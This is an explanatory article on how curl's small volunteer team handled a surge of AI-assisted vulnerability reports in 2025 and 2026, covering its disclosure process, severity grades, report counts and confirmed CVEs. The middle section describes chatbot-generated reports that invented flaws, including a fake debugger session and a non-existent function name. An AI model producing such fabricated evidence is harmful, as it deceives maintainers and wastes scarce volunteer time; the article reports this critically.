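# curl and the flood of valid AI-found bug reports in open source, 2025 to 2026

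## curl and how a vulnerability report is handled

curl is a free, open-source program that moves data to and from internet addresses. Someone types `curl` and a web address into a terminal, and the program fetches what is there; with other options it uploads files or logs in to a server first. The same code also comes as a library, libcurl, which programmers build into their own software so that they don't have to write the networking themselves. In 2025 and 2026 the project became a well-documented case of what happens to a small team when AI models get good at finding bugs. The record is unusually open because, under curl's disclosure policy, the team publishes every vulnerability report (a submission claiming that attackers could exploit a fault in the code) once it has dealt with it, whether or not the claim held up.

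curl began as httpget, a little over 100 lines of code that a Brazilian student, Rafael Sagula, put online in November 1996. Daniel Stenberg, a Swedish programmer who wanted daily currency rates for a chat-room bot, found it within days. He sent Sagula some patches, ended up maintaining the tool, and released it as curl in March 1998. In *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, the archive page of his blog, he estimates that libcurl, the project's library, now runs in thirty billion installations, on devices including phones, cars, televisions, medical devices, light bulbs and espresso machines. The estimate is rough because most users never tell the project they use it, so Stenberg has to look for curl's name in credit screens, licence lists and manuals. A single popular app can also shift the total by billions when it adopts or drops the library.

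In May 2026, curl had 176,000 lines of C code, excluding blank lines. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* puts this at 660,000 words, 12% more than the English *War and Peace*. His slides from the same month, *the state of curl* (2026), list 27 transfer protocols, 273 command-line options, 111 operating systems and 28 processor architectures. Whoever builds curl also chooses among optional outside libraries, including 11 alternatives for encryption, so two copies of the same release can contain quite different code.

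Very few people maintain curl. More than 1,500 have contributed at least one change, but in the twelve months to May 2026 Viktor Szakats made 1,504 changes, Stenberg 1,195 and Stefan Eissing 390, and no other human made more than 38. Stenberg has the final say on decisions, a role that open-source projects jokingly call "benevolent dictator for life". According to Stenberg's *curl 8.23.0*, the security team, which assesses vulnerability reports, had six members in October 2026: Stenberg, Szakats, Eissing, Max Dymond, Dan Fandrich and James Fuller. The same six make up the core team that runs the project, and membership is unpaid.

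curl has no company or foundation behind it. Stenberg draws his salary from wolfSSL, a firm that sells commercial curl support, and he is the only person who works on curl full-time, according to ITdaily's *Curl*. Donations go to an account at Open Collective, a service that holds money for groups without a legal form. It stood at $133,506 on 21 May 2026. That money pays for hosting, an annual meeting, stickers and some development work by Fandrich, Eissing, Szakats and others. Apple has shipped curl with its computers since 2001 and, Stenberg says, has never sponsored it.

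### Bugs and vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a bug, or fault in the code, that an attacker could use to harm the program's users. At curl, the security team decides which bugs qualify. The disclosure policy lists many kinds that normally do not, including small memory leaks, transfers that never finish, crashes with no worse effect, and problems that occur only when a programmer uses the library in a way the documentation warns against.

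In a hypothetical harmless case, a server answers a login attempt with a message of the wrong length. curl correctly abandons the login but fails to release the 200 bytes of memory that held the message. An application that retried every minute would lose a little under 300 kilobytes a day. The maintainers would fix the fault, but they would label the report "just a bug" because long-running applications already have to cope with growing memory use.

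Suppose an application uses curl to fetch a file and sends a secret login token with the request. The server replies that the file has moved to another host, and curl follows the redirect. Curl should drop the token before contacting the new host, but it fails to do so when the user has switched on one uncommon option. Whoever runs the new host can then log in as the user. This is a vulnerability, even if few people use the option. Curl's published records include a similar real flaw. Under some circumstances, curl could leak a token to a second host if the user's file of saved logins had an entry covering that host.

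A report can identify a real fault in the code but wrongly call it a vulnerability. People who call a report "valid" may mean only that the fault exists, or that it is a vulnerability, and counts of valid reports depend heavily on which meaning is used. A false positive describes a fault that doesn't exist, often because the reporter mistook documented behaviour for a bug.

### From submission to release

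One of the worst curl flaws in years went through the whole process in the autumn of 2026. Its number is CVE-2026-92392, where CVE stands for the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities and for the programme that issues the numbers. Luna Tong, of the AI company Anthropic, reported it on 15 September through HackerOne, a commercial platform on which only the reporter and the security team can read an open report. (Since 26 October the project has asked people to file less serious findings in public.)

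The team prefers a report that opens with a few sentences in the reporter's own words. Stenberg's guide for reporters, in *Category Archives*, also asks for a reproducer (a script or small program that triggers the flaw), a suggested patch, and the earliest version affected. Until the end of January 2026, curl also had a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the vulnerabilities they report. Stenberg writes that over almost seven years the bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost more than $100,000.

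Someone on the curl team answers a new report within an hour on average, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Several members then work out whether the claim is true, whether it is a security matter and how urgent it is. They run the reproducer, if there is one, and question the reporter. Most reports go no further, because the team either rejects them with an explanation or, if they describe ordinary bugs, moves them to the public tracker.

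Tong's report came with a packaged environment in which the team could watch the attack work, and they confirmed it within hours. The attack starts when an application uploads data to a malicious server over HTTP/2, a version of the web's protocol that carries several transfers on one connection. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply, and then cancels the transfer but leaves the connection open. curl cleans up but keeps a pointer to the memory that described the transfer, and the application then frees that memory. When curl later shuts down the connection, it can put new data from the server in that memory, follow the old pointer to it, and treat some of those bytes as the address of code to run. The server's operator can then run code on the user's machine.

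The next decision is the severity. Many organisations score vulnerabilities numerically with a system named CVSS. curl's team thinks that system is broken and uses four grades, which the policy defines roughly as follows:

- LOW: truly hard or unlikely to exploit, for instance because it depends on exact timing or a rare option.
- MEDIUM: less hard than that, though something else usually has to go wrong before it becomes serious.
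- HIGH: a serious problem in itself, with real-world impact, and not hard to trigger.
- CRITICAL: a remote attacker can easily take over a system in a common configuration, without logging in and without any action by the user.

The team rated the flaw HIGH rather than CRITICAL, even though it could let an attacker run code on the victim's machine, because an attack required several specific conditions. The upload had to be about 135 kilobytes, the attacker had to know the victim's processor type, and memory had to be laid out in an exact way that differs between Linux systems. Stenberg expected most attempts to end in a crash. Before this flaw, the project had rated only two others HIGH since 2021.

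The least severe problems, which the maintainers call "lower than LOW", also cause trouble. One reporter found that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a hostname that begins with a dot. The internet's naming system does not allow such names, so a victim would need a very odd local setup. The team fixed the fault in December 2025 but refused to give it a CVE number. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes. MITRE asked the team for its reasons three times before agreeing with the team on 24 June 2026. Stenberg defends the refusal by arguing that each new CVE creates work for security departments all over the world.

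The team usually starts writing the patch while still discussing severity, since a first attempt at a fix shows whether everyone has understood the problem. Fixes for LOW and MEDIUM flaws go into the public code as soon as they work. The team develops fixes for HIGH and CRITICAL flaws in a private copy and merges them into the public code at most 48 hours before the release. It has to merge them before the release because curl's automatic tests run only on public code.

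For each confirmed vulnerability, Stenberg also searches the source history for the exact change that introduced it, so that users can tell which versions are affected. He reported in *A twenty-five years old curl bug* (2024) that, as of December 2024, the median flaw had been in curl for 2,583 days, a little over seven years, before it was fixed. In 2026, posting as bagder, he reported that CVE-2026-3784 had set a new record, having been in the code for 24.97 years.

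The version range goes into a security advisory, a public document that explains the mistake, what triggers it and what it can lead to, and credits the people who found and fixed it. curl is a CVE Numbering Authority, so it may assign CVE numbers to its own flaws without asking anyone.

A serious flaw stays under embargo, an agreed period of secrecy, until the release that fixes it. About a week before the release, the team tells a closed mailing list for the makers of open-source operating systems, so that they can prepare their own updates. The list does not accept embargoes longer than seven days. The CVE details come out on release day, and the team announces them on its mailing lists. curl normally releases a new version every eight weeks, but for Tong's flaw the team cut the cycle to six and shipped curl 8.23.0 on 14 October 2026, with 24 security fixes.

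The fix still has to reach users' machines. Stenberg explains in *Supported curl versions and end of life* that the open-source project fixes only its newest version, though people still write in with questions about versions that are ten or even fifteen years old. Linux distributions that stay with an older curl have to backport the fix, which means adapting it to the version they use. Customers with support contracts can get curl's "Rock-solid" branches, which receive backported security fixes for five years. Stenberg (2025) reports in *survey 2025* that the median respondent to the project's 2025 user survey was one version behind the latest, but survey respondents are hardly typical curl users.

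A meeting in August 2026 shows why a vulnerable copy of libcurl can be hard to replace. A large American power-infrastructure company had found one in a Windows system folder and wanted the curl team to upgrade it. The team couldn't, because thousands of Windows applications use libcurl and many install their own copy, each built in its own way. A replacement from anyone except the original builder would probably crash the application. Stenberg advised the company to find out which program used the file.

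### How AI scanners differ from older tools

curl's maintainers had plenty of automatic help before AI. Compilers warn about suspicious code. Static analysers read the source without running it and look for known patterns of error. Fuzzing, which the project took up in the mid-2010s, feeds a program random input until something fails. Each has a blind spot. The analysers that curl used need a working build, so they examine only the code that belongs to one combination of operating system, options and libraries, and nobody can build all of curl's combinations. A fuzzer tests only the code that its input happens to reach.

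An AI scanner uses a language model to read source code and report suspected flaws. It doesn't need to build the code, so it can examine code for rare systems that older analysers had barely covered. Stenberg (2025), in *A new breed of analyzers*, thinks this is a main reason why the first scans of curl found so much. A scanner can also compare code with its comments. One scan found a comment that described a function's argument as optional, although the function would crash without it; the maintainers corrected the comment. Scanners can also use the model's knowledge of network protocols and other people's libraries. In telnet, an old protocol for remote login, the byte 255 marks the start of a command, so a program must send it twice to transmit it as ordinary data. A scanner found a place where curl sent it once. A conventional analyser would not normally flag that code, because it is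 valid C.

Because scanners rely on comments, an out-of-date comment may lead them to report a fault in code that works. Scanners can explain a flaw well and often propose a patch, though Stenberg finds that the patch usually needs more work. As of May 2026, he had not seen a scanner report a new kind of vulnerability, only more instances of known kinds.

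## What Stenberg said in April 2026 and the fabricated reports that came before

Through 2024 and most of 2025, the AI-written reports that reached curl's security team came mostly from people who had given a chatbot some curl code, asked it for a vulnerability and sent in the answer. They rarely came from purpose-built scanners. Often the model had invented the flaw. Maintainers call such reports "AI slop". In April 2026, after complaining about them for more than two years, Stenberg announced that they had stopped.

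### Two years of complaints

The first complaint dates from January 2024, when Stenberg wrote *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. He counted 415 vulnerability reports since the bug bounty began. The team had confirmed 64 as vulnerabilities and filed another 77 as ordinary bugs or similar, so about two thirds were useless. These hadn't bothered him much, because a bounty always attracts people who search the code for suspicious patterns and hope for a reward, and the team could reject their reports as quickly as clumsy spam. But chatbots made bad reports look good, and he wrote that "the better the crap, the longer time" a maintainer needs to see through it.

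He gave two examples. In the autumn of 2023, the day before curl was due to publish details of a serious flaw, a user reported that the fix had already leaked. The user mentioned having used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, which had made up the story from older curl flaws. The team closed the report quickly. The second report, on 28 December 2023, described a buffer overflow, a fault in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. It was in good English, included a proposed fix, and came from a user with a decent reputation on HackerOne. Stenberg read the code three times in nineteen minutes and couldn't find the overflow. He asked where it was, received more made-up details, and closed the report that afternoon.

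Even then, he expected somebody to build AI tools that really found vulnerabilities, and he thought a little human checking would greatly improve their results. He also expected more rubbish reports, which arrived before the useful tools did.

In a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog on 6 May 2025, Stenberg announced that every reporter would have to state whether they had used AI, and that curl would instantly ban anyone who sent slop. "We are effectively being DDoSed," he wrote, referring to distributed denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a server with requests from many machines at once. He added that the project had not yet seen a single valid security report made with AI help.

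Two months later, in July, Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of the year's submissions were AI slop and that about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Roughly three quarters of the reports were therefore neither vulnerabilities nor recognisable AI slop. Some of these were what he called "human slop", which wasted just as much time but lacked the obvious signs of a chatbot. People often conflate the two figures. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), for example, mentioned that slop had inundated the project and then immediately that fewer than 5% of the 2025 reports were legitimate, so a reader could easily conclude that the other 95% were AI fabrications.

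Nobody knows the true share of fabricated reports. In the slides for his February 2026 talk, *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, Stenberg (2026) put slop at "30-70% of submissions" and conceded that the exact rate was hard to assess. The team had to judge from the text, because reporters wouldn't admit to using AI. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, a write-up of the talk for the Linux news site LWN, reports that three or four people answered the form's new question about AI use honestly before everyone else learned to say no. Stenberg also told the audience that about one report in six used to describe a real security flaw, and that the figure had fallen to one in 20 or 30.

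In the July 2025 post, written just after a week with eight reports, Stenberg estimated that each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each. Some of them had about three hours a week for curl, so one convincing fake could use up all the time a volunteer had for the project that week.

### Taking one fabricated report apart

Stenberg's favourite example arrived in May 2025, days before the outburst about DDoS attacks. The HackerOne user evilginx (2025) claimed in *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* that a malicious server could corrupt curl's memory and perhaps run code on the user's machine. Like HTTP/2, HTTP/3 carries many streams of data over one connection. The supposed attack made streams 3 and 7 depend on each other, so that curl would loop and overwrite its own memory.

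The package looked like the work of a professional. It contained a patch for aioquic, a Python library for HTTP/3, as well as code for a malicious server and a script to start the attack. It also included a rule for detecting such attacks on a network and a risk rating of "High".

The main evidence was a session in gdb, a debugger that can pause a running program and inspect its memory. evilginx told the maintainers to stop curl at a function named `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame` and showed the program crashing inside it, at an exact address. One of the processor's registers, which hold the values it is working on, contained `4141414141414141`. 41 is the character code for the letter A, and the malicious server sends long runs of As. Anyone who has worked on memory bugs would take that as proof that the attacker's data had ended up somewhere it shouldn't be.

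The report was fabricated. The function does not exist, but its name sounds plausible because ngtcp2 is a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3. Stenberg notes in his slides, under the heading "LIES", that there is no crash and that the debugger session and register contents are also made up.

In hindsight, the text has some oddities. The debugger output is labelled "Expected Output". The patch identifies the before and after versions of a file as `1a2b3c4` and `d4e5f6a`, which look like counting sequences rather than the random-looking identifiers real software produces. The loop in the server code opens 50 streams, although the comment above it gives the number as 100. Searching the source code for the function's name would have exposed the forgery in seconds, but maintainers don't normally assume that a crash log is forged. Stenberg admitted at the talk that he "wasted far too much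 time" on the report.

Stenberg and his colleagues learned to recognise the fabricated reports by their style. They were too polite and too long, with too many bullet points and every word of the title capitalised. heise online's *To the point of burnout* describes one that opened with "Curl is software that I love" and included an apology in advance for any inaccuracy. These signs were useful while chatbots produced mostly nonsense, but not once chatbots also produced correct reports in much the same style.

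### From "may have dropped" to "gone"

curl stopped paying for vulnerabilities at the end of January 2026 and, for most of February, took reports through the code-hosting site GitHub instead of HackerOne. Stenberg sends his subscribers a weekly letter, and these letters show how long he remained unsure of the effect. In the one for 12 February, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, noted fewer reports but said that slop had already turned up in the new inbox. On 25 February Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, wrote that the inflow had "dried out substantially" and offered several guesses. Perhaps the missing money explained it, or perhaps the "sloptimists" hadn't yet worked out where to send things.

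GitHub lacked features the team needed, so curl went back to HackerOne, still without paying for reports. In his letter of 27 February 2026, Stenberg wrote that curl had received eight reports during the GitHub period, one of them a confirmed vulnerability. New reports came in as soon as the HackerOne inbox reopened, as if people had been waiting for it. In his letter of 13 March 2026, Stenberg said only that the frequency of slop "*may* have dropped" and that it was far too early for firm conclusions.

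He dropped that caution within about three weeks. On 3 April Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that the slop tsunami had become a "plain security report tsunami", with "less slop but lots of reports". Stenberg said many of the reports were really good and that he was spending hours on them every day.

*New problem*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, quotes a LinkedIn post in which Stenberg went further than "less slop". He wrote that curl had stopped getting AI slop over the last few months: "They're gone." Instead, the team was getting "an ever-increasing amount of really good security reports", almost all made with AI, at a rate that put it "under serious load".

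The letters from the same weeks are less sweeping and more useful, because they record what the team found when it checked the good reports. In his letter of 11 April 2026, Stenberg wrote that the team had received seven reports that week and had confirmed one as a vulnerability. He wrote that the quality remained high, but reporters still tended to send in what the team judged to be "just bugs", and in several recent cases the only fault was unclear documentation. Hardly any of the reporters helped with a fix.

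By then he was giving several interviews a week. The letter of 11 April links to new pieces at The Register, NPR and Elektroniktidningen. The first two were about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave partner companies and selected open-source maintainers access to Mythos, a model it had not released to the public, so they could find and fix flaws in widely used software.

Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Finding More Bugs Than Open-Source Teams Can Fight Off* (2026) followed on 17 April. It opens with the 181 "notifications of bugs or vulnerabilities" that Stenberg and six volunteers received in 2025, roughly as many as in the previous two years combined. The figure must mean vulnerability reports, since curl was fixing around 400 ordinary bugs per release that winter. Stenberg blamed the increase on tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, which made it easy to fill out a report form. OODA Loop's short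 notice of the article, under the same title, summarizes it as a warning that everybody is in danger when Mythos and similar tools find flaws faster than small teams can fix them.

In his letter of 18 April 2026, Stenberg wrote that "the avalanche keeps on going", with a report now arriving every 20 hours on average. He said the time of large amounts of slop was over and the team was instead suffering "under a massive load of good reports", which he called a better load to suffer under. That Friday he had confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release, then changed his mind and filed it as just a bug.

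In his blog post *High-Quality Chaos*, published on 22 April, Stenberg (2026) wrote that "the slop situation is not a problem anymore". Reports came at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all showed signs of AI use. He expected curl to publish perhaps 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, a record, and warned that some projects would struggle with the backlog unless they found more maintainers. Attackers could also use the same tools to find vulnerabilities and exploit them before the fixes reached users.

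Then the reports stopped for several days. In his letter of 24 April 2026, Stenberg wondered if he had jinxed it and passed on a joke that higher prices for AI use were to blame. He also mentioned a Swedish journalist who had visited his house to talk about curl, open source, digital infrastructure and AI. Realtid, a Swedish news site, had just published the first article from that visit.

### What "high quality" meant

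In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg put the confirmed rate, the share of reports that the team accepts as vulnerabilities, at 15 to 16%, about the level of 2024. Roughly five in six reports were therefore not vulnerabilities. Among the rest, a larger share than before identified a real fault of some kind, though he gave no number in the post. In the letter of 24 April, he had similarly said that each new AI scanning effort on curl's code turned up dozens or hundreds of issues that were "rarely actual vulnerabilities" and mostly small errors in code that few people use.

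The same month, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source projects for cloud computing, judged such reports by a different standard and found many of them poor. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) describes a drastic rise over the previous few months in "low quality vulnerabilities", meaning findings that pose little or no security risk, each of which could take hours or days to evaluate. For example, if a program only runs for someone who already has full control of the machine, a report that this person can use it to do privileged things is accurate but useless as a vulnerability report. Stenberg was comparing the new reports with fabrications such as a made-up debugger session, and an accurate report of a trivial bug is a great improvement on those. CNCF was asking whether a security team should have had to read such a report at all.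 The two descriptions are compatible, but a headline saying that AI reports are now "good" leaves out the time security teams spend on trivial findings.

The April claim has held up since. On 22 October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that fabricated reports had been "practically gone" since spring, although many people still believed that curl was overwhelmed by them. The team had received hundreds of reports in the last few months, and AI had played some part in every one. He found them typically accurate but far too wordy, often hundreds of lines long with the same explanation repeated several times. He added that the models, like human reporters, were still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at judging severity. His slides from earlier that month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe the typical submission as "polished, professional, often wrong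 about security".

In the October post, Stenberg replied to opponents of AI who kept advising him to ignore anything a model had helped to write. He won't, because some of the reports describe real vulnerabilities, and ignoring them would put users at risk for the sake of his principles. The support contracts he and a few colleagues sell also oblige them to deliver secure releases.

### Why the fabrications stopped

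Stenberg attributes the change to better tools. On LinkedIn he rejected another explanation, that HackerOne had begun filtering out junk reports before they reached him. He said HackerOne "did basically nothing new that could explain this" and that countless other projects, many of them not on HackerOne, had seen the same change.

curl's own history fits the filtering theory better than he allowed. Slop still reached the project in February through GitHub, where HackerOne couldn't have filtered anything. Then curl returned to HackerOne, and in *High-Quality Chaos* he dates the improvement from that very move: "From that day, the nature of the security report submissions have changed." Elsewhere Stenberg is vaguer and has the new era beginning "maybe at some point in March 2026". Eight reports in the GitHub period are too few for a proper comparison. And a customer of HackerOne might not notice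 a filter that worked well, so his word that nothing had changed there is weak evidence.

The experience of other projects refutes the theory. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, described the same change in a remark that Willison also quoted on 3 April: "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched." Kernel developers take security reports by email, so a filter at HackerOne can't explain why their reports improved in the same few weeks. Stenberg's own survey of other projects is weaker support because it was a quick poll of his Mastodon followers, which he himself called unscientific.

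The end of the bounty is a more serious rival explanation. Stenberg believed that many of the people who sent slop were after the money, which ranged from $500 to $10,000, and he thought this was why they labelled every report critical. They may have stopped when the bounty ended. The dates fit reasonably well, and this probably accounts for some of the drop at curl. But an audience member at his February talk came from a project that had never paid a bounty and had still seen such reports rise by 600%, so people clearly send slop even without a reward. Curl's decision also can't have changed what people sent to the kernel. And ending a bounty may put off bad reporters, but it gives nobody a reason to send twice as many good reports.

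Better tools explain both the rise in valid reports and the decline in fabricated ones, and there is some independent evidence that the tools have improved. Axios reported in March that Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.6, had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries in its initial testing. Stenberg's October post suggests how such progress would eliminate fabrications. Reports now often include a working reproducer, which used to be hard to produce and now takes "a prompt or two". Building curl and running the attack shows whether the crash occurs, a test the HTTP/3 report would have failed.

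In October 2025, as Willison noted at the time, Stenberg was already praising the "truly awesome findings" that one researcher, Joshua Rogers, had produced with a set of AI scanners. Other people were still sending slop. For a few more months, good results seem to have required specialised tools and the skill to use them. By mid-April 2026, according to CNCF, many commercially available models could find vulnerabilities with simple prompts. The people who used to submit bugs invented by chatbots may have kept working the same way, but with models that could now find real ones.

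## curl's own figures on reports and confirmed vulnerabilities

Stenberg claimed in April that reports come in faster than before and that most of them are right. Anyone can check both claims against the figures in his weekly letters, blog posts and slides, and against the project's numbered table of every vulnerability it has announced. But these figures don't all measure the same thing.

### How many reports arrive

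Before chatbots, curl received a vulnerability report about every four days. In January 2024, Stenberg counted 415 reports over a little less than five years, or roughly 90 a year. In 2025, curl received 181, or one every 48 hours. In mid-April 2026, Stenberg gave the average as one every 20 hours. *The pressure*, his blog post from May, put the rate at more than one a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate.

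The table collects the dated figures. Each weekly count comes from the letter Stenberg wrote at the end of that week.

| Period | Vulnerability reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to January 2024 | 415, about 90 a year | 64 (15%) |
| 2025 | 181, one every 48 hours | about 5% (July estimate) |
| Week to 13 December 2025 | 6 | 1 |
| Week to 20 December 2025 | 12 | 0 |
| Week to 27 December 2025 | 9 | 1 |
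| February 2026 | 8 | 1 |
| Week to 11 April 2026 | 7 | 1 |
| Mid-April 2026 | one every 20 hours | 15 to 16% |
| May 2026 | more than one a day | no figure |
| July 2026 | none accepted | none |
| Some days in October 2026 | about 10 a day | no figure |
| Week to 21 November 2026 | 8 | 0 |

The December figures suggest that the flood began before spring. Stenberg counted six reports in his letter of 13 December 2025, twelve in the one of 20 December and nine in the one of 27 December. That makes 27 in three weeks, or one every 19 hours, slightly faster than the April average. The total for 2025 doesn't show this because the rest of the year was quieter. So the main change between December and April was in the quality of the reports. The team confirmed two of the 27 December reports, about 7%, and Stenberg called several of the others slop.

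All three vulnerabilities awaiting publication on 13 December had been found with AI-powered tools. The weekly counts cover only HackerOne, and some of the good reports arrived by email, so the 7% figure is probably a little low.

The flow of reports is uneven, and several apparent slowdowns have proved temporary. Reports slowed in late April and again in mid-June. In his letter of 26 June 2026, Stenberg suspected the June lull was "a random fluke", since new reports had started coming in again as soon as curl 8.21.0 was out. The team took July off and accepted no reports that month. The worst stretch came in October. In his letter of 24 October 2026, Stenberg described receiving about ten new reports a day over a weekend and the days after it. That was around eight times the April rate, though it lasted only days.

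In his letter of 21 November 2026, Stenberg called the rate "somewhat more sensible", with eight reports in the week and none confirmed. That figure isn't directly comparable with the seven from April. Since 26 October, people have filed vulnerability reports rated below HIGH in curl's public issue tracker on GitHub, among ordinary bug reports, and Stenberg admitted in his letter of 5 December 2026 that this makes them harder to count. He had also noticed more people using AI to find faults and filing them as plain bugs, with no security claim. Some of those would probably have arrived as vulnerability reports a year earlier, so the number can fall even if people find as many faults as before.

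Batches also make report counts hard to interpret. On 5 November, Anthropic sent curl a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, and Stenberg filed them on GitHub one by one over several days to spare his colleagues. In his letter of 14 November 2026, he mentioned more than 50 reports since the change of policy but did not say whether they included the 45. Depending on the answer, other people had sent either hardly any reports or two or three a day.

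### How the team recognises AI

Stenberg says that AI now plays a part in every report. He infers this from the language, length and level of detail, because reporters rarely name a tool and the team doesn't much care which one they used. He also infers it from the very detailed duplicates the team now gets, in which different people describe the same flaw in a way he thinks humans writing on their own could not.

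This is decent evidence that AI wrote the reports, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaws. A person who found a bug by hand and asked a chatbot to turn their notes into good English would submit a similar report. The curl team can't judge by reputation either, because most of its reports come from strangers, many using pseudonyms.

Evidence of AI use is sometimes firmer for confirmed vulnerabilities, because curl credits the finder. In its records for the October release, one entry names "Luna with Claude", and at least six of the 24 name Joshua Rogers, the researcher whose AI-assisted findings Stenberg had praised a year earlier. Rogers is now listed under Aisle, a security company that also reported six of the 18 vulnerabilities in June. AI certainly helped find a good share of the flaws curl published in 2026, though nobody can give an exact figure.

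### How many become published vulnerabilities

Counts of published vulnerabilities are more reliable than counts of reports, but they lag behind them. The January figure below, for example, covers flaws reported in 2025. Releases are six to ten weeks apart, so the last column gives a weekly rate.

| Release | Date | Weeks since the previous release | New CVEs | CVEs per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
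| 8.18.0 | 7 January 2026 | – | 6 | – |
| 8.19.0 | 11 March | 9 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 8.20.0 | 29 April | 7 | 8 | 1.1 |
| 8.21.0 | 24 June | 8 | 18 | 2.3 |
| 8.22.0 | 2 September | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 8.23.0 | 14 October | 6 | 24 | 4.0 |
| 8.24.0 | due 9 December | 8 | 19 pending | 2.4 |

The July break explains most of the drop in September. Excluding that month, ten CVEs in the remaining five and a half weeks is about 1.8 a week, not far below the rate in June. The peak was in October, and Stenberg noted in his letter of 9 October 2026 that 24 CVEs was a record for a single release.

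curl had published 69 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-October, based on how the project numbers them. In an older copy of curl's table, the January release starts at number 171. The running total was 180 after the March release, according to Stenberg's release notes, and 215 on 2 September, according to a later copy of the table. The October release brought the running total to 239. The count for the year is 70 if it includes one vulnerability in wcurl, a small companion tool whose flaws the project lists separately. If all 19 pending vulnerabilities are published on 9 December, the year's total will be 88, or 89 with wcurl.

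Stenberg raised his forecast of curl's CVE count for 2026 twice, but it remained too low. In April he expected "closer to 50" for the whole year. That roughly matched the rate so far, since ten CVEs already published and six due at the end of April made 16 in four months, or 48 in twelve. A month later, with twelve more confirmed and half the release cycle still to go, he expected at least 60. In his letter of 12 June 2026, he projected more than 70. curl passed the April figure in October and will pass the June figure in December.

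In that June letter he also wrote that the first half of 2026 would bring more CVEs than 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined. By the table's numbering, the two were closer to a tie, with 36 in the first half of 2026 and between 36 and 39 in the three earlier years. His point largely holds, though, because the first 170 entries accumulated between October 2000 and the end of 2025. The busiest year before 2026 was 2016, with 24, and the project matched that in one release in October.

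The autumn figures are harder to interpret than the spring ones because the team changed its standard. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, his November post about the Anthropic batch, Stenberg explains that curl is gradually raising the requirements for LOW severity and now more often treats problems that seem "too ridiculous or unlikely" as just bugs. Some of what the team turned down in November would have received a CVE number in May. Nobody has counted how many, but under the old rules more than 19 would have been pending in December.

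Two days after the October release, the team had already confirmed five new vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's letter of 16 October 2026. That queue grew to 13 by 24 October, 18 by 14 November, and 19 by 5 December. The rise from 13 to 18 equals the five that the team had accepted from Anthropic's batch. All other reports in those three weeks produced no net increase, so new confirmations had nearly stopped outside that one scan. The stricter standard may partly explain this. Stenberg didn't treat the slowdown as the end. Another 25 findings from Anthropic arrived in early December, all supposedly of LOW severity, and the team put them aside until after the release.

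### What "mostly correct" means

In April, Stenberg said that 15 to 16% of vulnerability reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities. In November he wrote that an average of about 43% of reports had described "just a bug" earlier in the year. Added together, these figures put the share of reports that point to a real fault in curl at a little under 60%.

The sum is only approximate, because one figure describes the situation in April and the other averages most of the year. The November post provides a check. The team confirmed 11% of Anthropic's 45 findings, which Stenberg said was below the average for 2026. The year's confirmed rate must therefore be above 11%, and adding 43% gives a total above 54%. Both totals support "mostly correct", provided that "correct" means that the fault exists.

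A comparison with the 415 reports that came in before AI flooded the inbox is more surprising.

| Verdict | 2019 to January 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 15% | 15 to 16% (April) |
| Just a bug | 19% | about 43% (average before November) |
| Neither | 66% | about 41% |

The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities has returned to its earlier level after falling to about 5% in 2025, an unusually bad year. The only improvement over the earlier period is in reports of ordinary bugs.

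Percentages also conceal what happened to the amount of reading. At 90 reports a year, the old two thirds meant about 60 reports that led nowhere. One report every 20 hours is nearly 440 a year, and 41% of that is about 180. The average report is much better than it used to be, and the team still has to read about three times as many useless ones. (Some of them are probably duplicates, since Stenberg lists several people running the same tools as a problem in his October slides. A duplicate can be perfectly accurate and still tell the team nothing new.)

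The confirmed rate may not have stayed at 15 to 16% after April. The figures for the release at the end of that month roughly match it, since one report every 20 hours for seven weeks is 59 reports, and eight vulnerabilities out of 59 is 14%. But the June release had 18 vulnerabilities. At the April rate, curl would have needed about 115 reports in eight weeks, or two a day, and Stenberg spoke only of "more than one" a day. Either reports came in faster than his phrase suggests, or the confirmed rate rose, perhaps to a quarter. These estimates are rough because the team doesn't always confirm a report in the release cycle in which it arrives, and one report can contain several flaws.

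A rise would make sense, however, given who was reporting. A company such as Aisle, whose staff know the code and check what their tools produce, can contribute a third of a release's vulnerabilities, while most reporters have never sent curl anything before. The 15 to 16% is an average over both groups, so neither should be expected to match it.

### How serious they are

Nearly all of the vulnerabilities are LOW or MEDIUM, and Stenberg wrote in his slides that "new findings tend to be less serious". The January release had two MEDIUM and four LOW. Stenberg's release notes list four MEDIUM and 14 LOW for June, and curl's table lists one MEDIUM and eight LOW for September, excluding wcurl. The three releases total 26 LOW and seven MEDIUM. The twelve vulnerabilities in March and April were also below HIGH. The only HIGH of the year is the HTTP/2 flaw from October, and there has been no CRITICAL.

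LOW covers quite a range. Three of the October flaws give an idea:

- A program that builds a message out of parts nested inside parts, to an extreme depth, can crash when curl cleans up afterwards.
- A server can set a cookie so long that curl saves it to the user's cookie file but can't read the line back. The next time curl loads the file, it stops at that line and ignores every cookie after it.
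- A malicious server for TFTP, a very simple file-transfer protocol, can answer a download request as though it were an upload. curl may then send it data left over from an earlier, unrelated transfer.

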